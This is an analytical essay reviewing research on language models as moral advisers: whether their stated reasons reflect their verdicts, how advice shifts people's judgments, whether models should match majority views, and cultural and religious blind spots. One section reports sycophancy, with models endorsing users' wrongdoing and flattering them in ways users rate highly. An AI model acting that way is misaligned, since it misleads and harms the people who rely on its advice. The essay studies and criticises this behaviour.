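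Reasons also give people something to challenge. If a hospital denies Bauer protection as a whistleblower without giving a reason, Bauer can do little more than object. If the hospital says it did so because Bauer went to the newspaper out of spite, Bauer can produce the emails showing two earlier reports that the hospital ignored.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

All of this may put too much trust in what people and models say about themselves. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute some of this research, but if it is right, people's moral behaviour depends partly on things few of them would give as a reason.

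Shaw and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4.1 and three small open models. They placed a short, unrelated story before each dilemma, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In the grey scenarios from MoralChoice, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the story. In dilemmas from Reddit, they changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points, yet the moral values in the models' explanations did not change significantly. The program that classified those values recognised only five broad types, so it could have missed subtler changes. But the result suggests that the explanations often left out something that had affected the verdict.

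Machidon and colleagues accept this limit and treat the reasons in their study as what people and models express, without assuming that those reasons caused the verdicts. Wu and Dreher also warn that a model's explanation of its answer may not reveal what shaped it. The ratings in their study show that people and models say different things about Bauer, but they don't show how either reached a judgment.

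People can challenge a stated reason even if it didn't produce the verdict. A judge's written opinion may leave out an instinctive dislike of the defendant, but an appeal court can still find that the reasons given don't support the ruling. However, a model's stated reason helps predict its next verdict only if that reason influenced the first one.

Lazar proposes looking for coherence across many cases. A model can easily justify either side of a single dilemma, but keeping to the same justifications as the cases change is harder. Lazar describes a test in which models compared a series of increasingly desirable outcomes with a fixed alternative. As the outcomes improve, a coherent model should choose them over the alternative more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a pretrained model scored 10%.

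Users can check a single reason in much the same way. Suppose a model criticises Bauer for going to the newspaper without first trying the compliance department. The user can present the case again in a new conversation, adding that Bauer went to the compliance department first and got no reply. If the model is just as critical but now cites the harm to the hospital's reputation, the missing report to the compliance department probably did not decide the first verdict.

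## What models' moral advice does to the people who take it

Someone in Dr Bauer's position might well ask a chatbot what to do before telling a colleague. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. A 2025 Ipsos poll found that nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for personal advice, according to the references in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). On the narrower question of emotional support or guidance, the Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When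 AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

None of these figures covers moral questions separately. But the dilemmas on Reddit's forum were mostly about what people owe to family, friends and partners, so many requests for relationship advice are probably also for moral advice.

### How people rate the advice

In Alan Turing's test, a judge reads text and tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) applied the idea to moral judgments. Thirty people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family answered 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 230 people then read some of these answers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

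Participants correctly told the model's answers from human ones 64% of the time with the older model, davinci-002, and 71% with the newer davinci-003, compared with 50% for random guessing. The newer model was probably easier to spot because it was wordy and tended to repeat the question. People also took typos and the word "I" as signs of a human author. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typos, accuracy fell, dropping below 60% in the most emotional dilemmas.

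In those dilemmas, such as the footbridge, participants agreed with the models' answers more than with people's. Yet in every kind of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but the disagreement could have caused the belief. Participants had to guess which answers were machine-written, and someone who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. The words "lives" and "saving" predicted disagreement, for example, and the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian and trusted them less because of it. Researchers have to control what participants are told about the source to show that the belief itself lowers agreement.

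Other studies compared models with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). But GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the published columns.

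Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by choosing 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4 came out. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and didn't tell the raters who had written what. They ran this pilot study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 2023 with 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 ethics specialists, mostly academics and clergy. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Raters who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The public preferred it 59.6% of the time, the specialists 55.5% and the students 51.3%, and only the public's preference was clearly above chance. Just 11 specialists made this comparison, so their result is weak evidence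 of what experts prefer.

In the main experiment, 642 new participants each saw five of the dilemmas in one of three ways.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human expert |
|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that people who at first resisted the chatbot's advice became more accepting once they saw how good it was. The experiment can't show that anyone changed their mind, because each person saw only one version. The question also differed between versions. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. Someone could find the chatbot's reply more useful and still prefer to talk to a person. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows,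 where naming the sources lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

Appiah replied to the researchers that the AI was persuasive and had found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If that is right, high ratings may show only that the advice is well written and familiar, and such advice can still be wrong about the case.

### Whether the advice changes minds

People may like a model's advice without following it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model argues against a judgment someone has just made. In Japan, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answers and played a video of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) writing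 out the case for the opposite view. Participants read the text aloud and judged again. Of the 130 participants, 42 changed sides in the switch dilemma and 48 in the footbridge dilemma.

That is about a third, but the study had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, and no group that read one from a person. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated sacrificial dilemmas days apart, between 8% and 20% of people changed their answers without hearing any argument. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal, although it is only one step on the scale. People who have just read the opposing case aloud in front of an experimenter may also feel expected to reconsider.

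People who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Either persuasion or ordinary wavering could explain this. General trust in AI made no clear difference. Older participants reversed their judgments somewhat more often than students (39% against 23% in the switch dilemma), but chance could explain the overall difference between the age groups. Only nine of the 74 older people had ever used a language model, so unfamiliarity may also have contributed.

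Landes and colleagues tested whether moral advice influences people differently when they think it comes from an AI rather than a human. They gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which favoured either the generous option or the selfish one. Some participants read that it came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Judgments differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which option the advice favoured, but the supposed author made no significant difference. Participants did rate the philosopher as more reliable, so their trust in an adviser was a poor predictor of how much the advice would influence them.

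*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

In another experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether the reasons in the advice persuaded people. After chatting with a model, 663 people read its recommendation to take the selfish option. Some versions gave sensible reasons, some only restated the dilemma, and some gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found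 that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. In a grey case this check will rule out very little advice, because there are sensible-sounding arguments for both sides. A user who would have accepted advice to sell the laptop online might just as easily have accepted advice to keep the promise.

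### Whether the change lasts

A seven-point shift on a slider may be gone by the next morning. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for longer-lasting effects with two versions of GPT-4o, one set up to reason from duties and the other from consequences. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of the two versions, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged them once more without a chatbot.

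The researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, a method that measures a person's utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm leads to the better outcome, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both count against the harm. Let c be the share of the conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and a the share of the others. The utilitarian score U and the deontological score D are then:

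U = a − c

D = c / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does no good, and in six of the ten where it does, has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. Someone who accepts the harm whenever it does good and rejects it otherwise has a U of 1. Calculating D would then mean dividing by zero, so the researchers had to leave out one participant who answered this way.

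The two groups had almost the same scores at the start. Talking to the duty version raised people's D, and talking to the consequences version raised their U. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by a large amount, 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. This part of the study had no group without a chatbot, but both groups answered the same dilemmas equally often, so repetition alone can't explain why they moved apart.

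Memory might explain some of the effect. The last test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot, and two weeks isn't long enough to forget every verdict. A participant could remember deciding against a particular sacrifice without having become more attached to duty in general. New dilemmas in the last test would have helped to distinguish memory from a general change in moral views.

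A second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a group that never used a chatbot, and both versions again shifted people's scores. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, such as legalising euthanasia and making vaccination compulsory. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the duty version reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 by raising their D. The consequences version had no such effect on any policy. These estimates cover only one route by which the chatbot might affect political views, so they don't by themselves show that people who talked to the duty version supported the policies less overall.

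### When people have money to give away

All these participants answered hypothetical questions, but Maier and colleagues tested decisions about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

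| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trust in the adviser, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Adviser endorsed the user's choice | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality, and they trusted the adviser more. But donations didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The human advisers were strangers who wrote 65 words on average, compared with the chatbot's 525, so some of them may have made little effort. Only 64% of the people advised by a human believed they were talking to one, though the donation results were the same among those who did.

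The published figures don't establish that AI advice had no effect on donations. They imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice that runs from about £10 less to £1 more. A fall of £10 would be a third of the average donation.

If the effect really was small, the money may be part of the reason, since moving a slider towards generosity costs nothing, whereas a larger donation might cost the winner £20. But Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice to be dishonest, whether from a person or an AI, made people more dishonest even though their decisions had financial consequences. Rotterdam School of Management describes a similar result, in which people told that unethical advice came from an AI behaved no differently from people who didn't know.

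A better explanation is that ChatGPT had no assigned position to defend in the donation chats, whereas in the experiments that changed people's judgments, the researchers chose a position and had the model defend it. ChatGPT could go along with whatever the user wanted, and it usually did. If one person plans to give £10 and another £60, and the adviser approves of both plans, the average donation stays at £35.

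When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats, it suggested an average of £36.70. A model's answer to an isolated question may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone who already has a view. Likewise, the preference for inaction that earlier experiments found might influence users who arrive undecided but largely disappear when users say what they intend to do.

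### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Approving of a user's plan does little harm in a chat about a donation, but in a quarrel between two people it can mean siding with whichever of them is using the model.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judgments of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, with those of humans. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time. In 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

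One Reddit poster left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top comment said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In the study's summary, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The study also used only posts in which the community had condemned the poster, so a model could disagree with the community only by being more lenient. On an ordinary mix of posts, GPT-4 had blamed posters almost as often as Reddit did, though Russo and colleagues noted in a preprint that models often defaulted to "acceptable".

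Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is a poor baseline because its users like to argue. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held up when they used judgments from paid online raters instead. The donation chats also support this finding, since the AI endorsed the user's choice much more often than human advisers with similar instructions did. But keeping most of a lottery prize is hardly misconduct, so those chats don't show how often a human adviser would excuse a lie or a broken promise.

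Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum where the community had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants chatted live with a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own past. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the supported group differed from the criticised group on seven-point scales.

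| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after criticism, but in 50% after support.

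The effect was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, as one would expect if they had already made up their minds. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still a large shift for one short conversation. But this is a shift in stated intentions, and the donation experiment suggests that it may not carry over to what people do.

The experiments also lacked a neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The half-point difference could therefore mean that support made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. In the donation study, which did have a group without advice, an adviser that mostly agreed had no clear effect. If personal conflicts work the same way, a chatbot's approval may barely change users' willingness to apologise. They would still lose out by not asking a friend, who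 might have told them to apologise.

Being more willing to apologise isn't always better. The community had judged the posters in the imagined conflicts to be at fault, but nobody established who was to blame in the conflicts people brought from their own lives. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and a chatbot that criticised them would have given them bad advice.

The supportive replies gave participants less information for judging this themselves, because the replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. Participants still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would ask the same adviser again. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding sycophancy, and users may not recognise it. Participants often called the supportive models "objective"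 or "fair", even when the replies only echoed their own views.

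## Whether a model ought to judge as people do, and as which people

Cheng and colleagues counted it against the models that they endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. The models may well have been too lenient, but the difference alone doesn't prove it, because the people could have been too harsh. Getting from a difference to a fault takes an extra step, which studies often leave unstated:

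1. People judge this question one way, and the model judges it another way.
2. On questions of this kind, a model ought to judge as those people do.
3. So the model is at fault.

Experiments can establish the first statement but not the second, which is a moral claim. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* argues that, in research on driverless cars too, what people think never settles what ought to happen without an added moral premise. Yet most evaluations test whether models match human judgments, according to Snoswell and colleagues. Machidon and colleagues also measure agreement with human majorities, but say they don't treat the majority view as the moral truth.

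Some faults in a model can be identified without comparing it with people, such as contradicting itself when the wording changes, missing the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully", or falsely reporting that fewer people will die. Whether a model ought to judge as people do matters when it has understood the case, answers consistently and still reaches a verdict that most people reject, because the disagreement could count against either the model or the people. For example, most people denied a kidney to a patient who had given up a harmful habit, while most of the newer models chose at random between that patient and another.

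*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt et al., 2026) separates two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a member of population π will give judgment j on question q. The other is to reach a judgment by valid reasoning from the principles of a moral theory. A model could correctly predict that 60% of people would refuse the dying mother's request without having a sound argument for refusing. It is also possible for a model to argue validly from utilitarian principles that the son should help, and so disagree with most people. But valid reasoning doesn't supply a standard for the model's judgments either, because somebody still has to choose the theory.

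### Why people's judgments might set the standard

One argument is about legitimacy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that the public in a liberal democracy should help shape policy. If a policy matches public preferences, that is therefore a reason in its favour, though not a decisive one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

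This is a good argument for giving people a say over the principles a model follows, but not for making the model match their verdict on every case. Voters might support a rule that ignores patients' ages, even though most of them would pick the younger of two patients in a survey.

Shared moral beliefs also help people cooperate and anticipate what others will do. A nurse can work more easily with a colleague whose judgments are predictable. But a machine that followed a published rule would be predictable too, so this argument for having a model judge as people do is strongest where nobody has written a rule.

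Finally, there is no other test that everyone accepts. In the switch dilemma, utilitarians would divert the trolley and some deontologists would not. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that strict egalitarians should toss a coin, which would give each of the six people a 50% chance of survival. These theories also rest partly on a small number of philosophers' intuitions about particular cases, and those intuitions can also shift with framing. Ignoring the public to avoid the tyranny of the majority could therefore lead to "the tyranny of the unusual few".

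### Why they might not

Savulescu and colleagues also set out the opposing case. In trolley experiments, many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminate by race, class or disability. No majority would make it right for a self-driving car to spare people of one ethnic group first. Almost everyone once accepted views about women that now look like prejudice. A model that matched public opinion two centuries ago would have advised wives to obey their husbands.

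People's judgments can also conflict with their own choices. In one survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of participants preferred driverless cars that would save the most lives. But they rated their willingness to buy at 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect them and their families, and at 19 for one that would sacrifice them. A developer who wanted a car to judge as people do would have to choose between what people recommend and what they would buy.

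Combining several people's views creates a further problem. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises Delphi, an early model trained on many people's moral judgments, and argues that averaging such judgments leads to contradictions. In an invented example, three people consider the dying mother's request and vote on two premises and a conclusion.

| | Her request is sincere | A sincere request justifies helping | The son should help |
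|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

A more consistent judge might improve on the crowd's judgments. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes some researchers' hope that machines could reason from moral principles without human prejudice, ignorance or selfishness.

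Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, reply that removing a bias doesn't make a judge neutral. A model that always chose inaction in the deer case could become consistent by always having the deer killed or by always sparing it. Both options are consistent, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds. Dentella and colleagues add that some biases are useful. A 10% death rate and a 90% survival rate are the same fact, but a doctor may have good reason to give a frightened patient the second figure.

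Consistency is not enough, since a model that always gave the kidney to the richer patient would be consistent. But this argument is much weaker when extended to the yes-no bias, because it is hard to see what use a preference for the word "no" could have. If a model's advice reverses between two logically equivalent questions, at least one of its answers is unreliable.

Savulescu and colleagues propose a compromise in which policymakers treat public judgments as evidence. Policymakers would first screen out judgments that depend on framing or come from unrepresentative samples, then check the rest against several moral theories. The Moral Machine preference for saving more lives passes this check fairly well, since utilitarians support it and so do contractualists, who ask what people would choose without knowing which person they would be. The preference for saving women fails because none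 of the main theories supports it.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* discusses the same approach for allocating organs and ventilators, but concedes that it isn't clear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition. Savulescu and colleagues likewise have no procedure for handling a popular judgment that some theories support and others reject. Many grey cases involve such judgments, so the method can rule out prejudice and still leave the dying mother's request undecided.

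### Three ways to answer a divided question

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people would refuse the mother's request and 40 would help, and that nobody can show that either group is wrong. A developer could train a model to give the majority's answer, to reproduce the split, or to set out the reasonable positions. The table shows what would happen if 100 sons in the same situation asked for advice.

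| Target | What the 100 sons receive | If one of them asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | All are told to refuse | He gets the same answer |
| Split | About 60 are told to refuse and 40 to help | He gets the opposite answer 48% of the time |
| Reasonable positions | All get the case for refusing and the case for helping | He gets the same two cases |

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralism. A distributionally pluralistic model reproduces the split in people's answers, an Overton pluralistic model sets out the different positions, and a steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a moral theory. A model that always gives the majority's answer is not pluralistic in any of these ways.

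Reproducing the split in people's judgments suits a simulation. If about 60 in every 100 people would answer a survey question on assisted dying with a refusal, a researcher trying to predict the survey's results needs a model that refuses about as often. A model that always sided with the majority would wrongly predict unanimity. Each simulated answer depends on chance, but this does no harm because nobody acts on any single answer.

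Only the single answer matters to a patient. Two mothers with the same illness and wishes could receive different treatment solely because of a random number. A son who disliked the advice could keep asking until it changed. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a model of this kind would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

Lotteries can be fair. If two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, a coin toss gives them equal chances of getting it. But a 60/40 draw would favor whichever patient the public preferred. In the mother's case there is nothing scarce to share out, so a lottery wouldn't make the decision any fairer.

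Patients already face a lottery, since their treatment can depend on which doctor they see, but few people think this is a good feature of medicine. A doctor can also explain a judgment and reconsider it, whereas a model built to match the split would have to keep the answer it drew at random whatever the family told it, or the proportions would no longer match.

Setting out the positions avoids the lottery and still shows the son that people disagree, but it is hard to decide which positions to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second test could let prejudice back in, so they allow for further restrictions. A list can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one, so they suggest stating how much support each answer has, although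 models were poor at this in 2024.

There is little evidence on how well models meet this target for particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found only four that met its criteria for testing Overton pluralism against human views. All four used a general population, and none checked whether the answers covered the views within a particular country or social group.

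### One model against a crowd

Comparing a single model with a hundred people may seem unfair, because one person's repeated answers would also vary less than a crowd's. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users would consult the same system. The spread of its answers would then be the spread of advice that society receives.

The reply does show that uniform advice carries a risk. If refusing is right, about 60 of 100 families get the right advice when each consults a different person, and all 100 get it when they consult a model that always refuses. If helping is right, about 40 get the right advice from people and none get it from the model. If the two possibilities are equally likely, 50 families get the right advice on average either way, but the model is right for every family or wrong for every family.

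But the reply doesn't show that any one of the model's answers is worse than a person's, and uniformity isn't always a defect. People generally want courts to treat like cases alike, and a transplant network applies the same rules to everyone on its list. Where the loss of variety matters, the model could describe the disagreement in every answer, which would inform all 100 families without giving any of them a random verdict.

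The kidney experiments were also more like one person filling in a questionnaire than a system in use, because a hospital would probably ask about each patient in a new conversation. But the objection does not apply to the results on indecision. A single person can be undecided, so it was fair to compare how often people and models chose to flip a coin.

### Lay people, professionals and those affected

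The public has a good claim to set the standard for rules that apply to everyone or that divide shared resources. Professionals usually know more about the facts and their own legal duties. But *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that doctors are often biased and have their own ideas of fairness. Professional philosophers also did no better than lay people when assessors compared the two groups' responses to moral stories.

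Judgements about disability show why the people affected should have a say. Savulescu and colleagues report research in which participants always chose to save a non-disabled person before a disabled one, even when the disability was mild. Many medical practitioners also see disability as a serious disadvantage. Yet surveys suggest that disabled people are highly satisfied with their lives, and most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. A model that matched the judgements of the public or of doctors might be copying a factual mistake about life with a disability.

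Those affected are not impartial, though, since every patient waiting for a kidney stands to gain or lose from the rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* also cites the economist Amartya Sen's warning that people who have lived with deprivation may come to expect too little. It seems best to divide the question among patients, who know what living with a condition is like; doctors, who know what a treatment can achieve; and the public, which should help decide how to share what it pays for.

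Whichever population sets the standard, a model can match its average and still be far off for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a model that reverses two groups' views. In the mother's case, suppose that religious people and others are equally numerous, and that 80% of religious people and 40% of others would refuse, which makes 60% overall. A model that predicted 40% for religious people and 80% for others would also predict 60% overall. Its distribution gap would be zero for the whole population but 0.40 for each group.

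### Misjudged values outside the West

Models estimate the values of some populations less accurately than those of others. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey measured six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the survey's statements from one to five, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

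*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The underestimates remained when the researchers used local languages in nine countries with 4,666 new participants. A separate test, based on a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries, gave a similar result.

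The participants answered online, so they may be more educated and internationally connected than their neighbours. People in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently, which could account for part of the gap. The GPT models are old, but Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, found a similar pattern with 20 models and other surveys. The average correlation between models and survey answers was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

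UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes Zewail's conclusion that social scientists should not replace human participants with models. So even in a simulation, where a model should reproduce how people's judgments divide, it may get that division wrong for much of the world.

These studies concern what models report about other people, which may differ from the models' own verdicts. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models for their own judgments in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When a scenario left it unclear how well public institutions worked, verdicts varied more between languages than for private dilemmas about friends or fairness. The main planned comparison, with scenarios that described the institutions explicitly, was not statistically significant, so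 the evidence is tentative.

Evading tax looks worse where the money pays for schools than where officials steal it. So people in two countries may share the same values but disagree about tax evasion because their circumstances differ. A model that applied one country's majority view in the other could give bad advice even if it judged everyone's values correctly.

### Answers that leave out religion

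A model can also neglect a group by omitting the considerations its members would raise. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. None of the questions asked directly about religion. Another model checked the answers and found that only about 8% mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

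The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up if two ordinary people discussed such questions. On average they answered "maybe", and even non-religious participants gave moderate ratings. But the 8% figure overstates how unusual the models are, because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 questions, out of 343, with the greatest mismatch between people and models. The two scales also measure different things, since people rated what they expected and the checker rated what an answer contained.

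The checker may also have missed some mentions of religion. When one user asked what to do after making many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggested apologies, practical changes and, in serious cases, talking to a therapist or a "spiritual advisor", yet the researchers present this as an answer with no religious content. They also conclude that models mention religion more readily in response to abstract questions than practical ones, but they describe the scores for grief as relatively high in one place and among the lowest in another.

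The researchers, who belong to a consortium of faith-based and research institutions, say they are not trying to settle which values models should hold. Their results show why the missing premise matters. People's average rating for "How old is the universe?" was also at least "maybe", but an answer of 13.8 billion years isn't worse for leaving out religion. People can expect something in a conversation without wanting it, and neither expecting it nor wanting it shows that a good answer must include it.

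The omission is more serious in the dying mother's case. Many people who would refuse her request would do so for religious reasons, so a model that claimed to set out the reasonable positions but omitted those reasons would misrepresent the disagreement. A model that mentions religion may still not treat religions evenly. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) finds that models respond differently to a proposed conversion depending on which religion the person would be leaving. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could ask whether the user wants a religious perspective, though the son might decline one that his mother would want.

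## Deciding what role a model may have in a consequential decision

How much harm a model does by leaving out religion depends on how it is used. If a hospital ethics committee uses the model to add to its own list of arguments, the chaplain can add the religious arguments it missed. If the hospital lets the model decide, the omission may determine the outcome.

Suppose a 70-year-old man has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks, and his doctors think he probably won't recover. His wife wants the ventilator switched off, but his daughter wants it kept on. He left no instructions. The hospital's ethics committee could ask a model to list the considerations, criticise the committee's draft judgment, recommend a verdict, or make the decision itself.

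### Four roles, from listing to deciding

When a model only lists considerations, it doesn't matter whether its verdict would have matched the committee's, but a lopsided list can still do harm. In the Reddit dilemmas, autonomy came up about four times as often in models' responses as in people's. Here, a model's list might emphasize what the man would have wanted and omit the daughter's belief that nobody may choose the time of a death. Committee members should write their own lists before they see the model's. Comparing the lists would also show whether the model's adds anything.

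When a model criticises a draft, people have already reached a view, and the main danger is that the model will simply agree with it, as ChatGPT usually did in the donation chats. The committee could write a second draft with the opposite conclusion and have the model criticise each one in a separate conversation, without saying which draft is the committee's own. If the model praises both, its praise is not evidence that either is sound. If it finds serious faults only in the draft that recommends switching the ventilator off, members learn that it favours keeping the ventilator on.

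A model's recommendation can change the outcome even when the committee makes the final decision. Differences between human and model verdicts therefore matter, as does advice that changes depending on whether a treatment has already started. A model's failure to express doubt also matters, because a firm recommendation can make a grey case look settled. Members should vote before they read the recommendation, and the model should give the best argument against its own advice.

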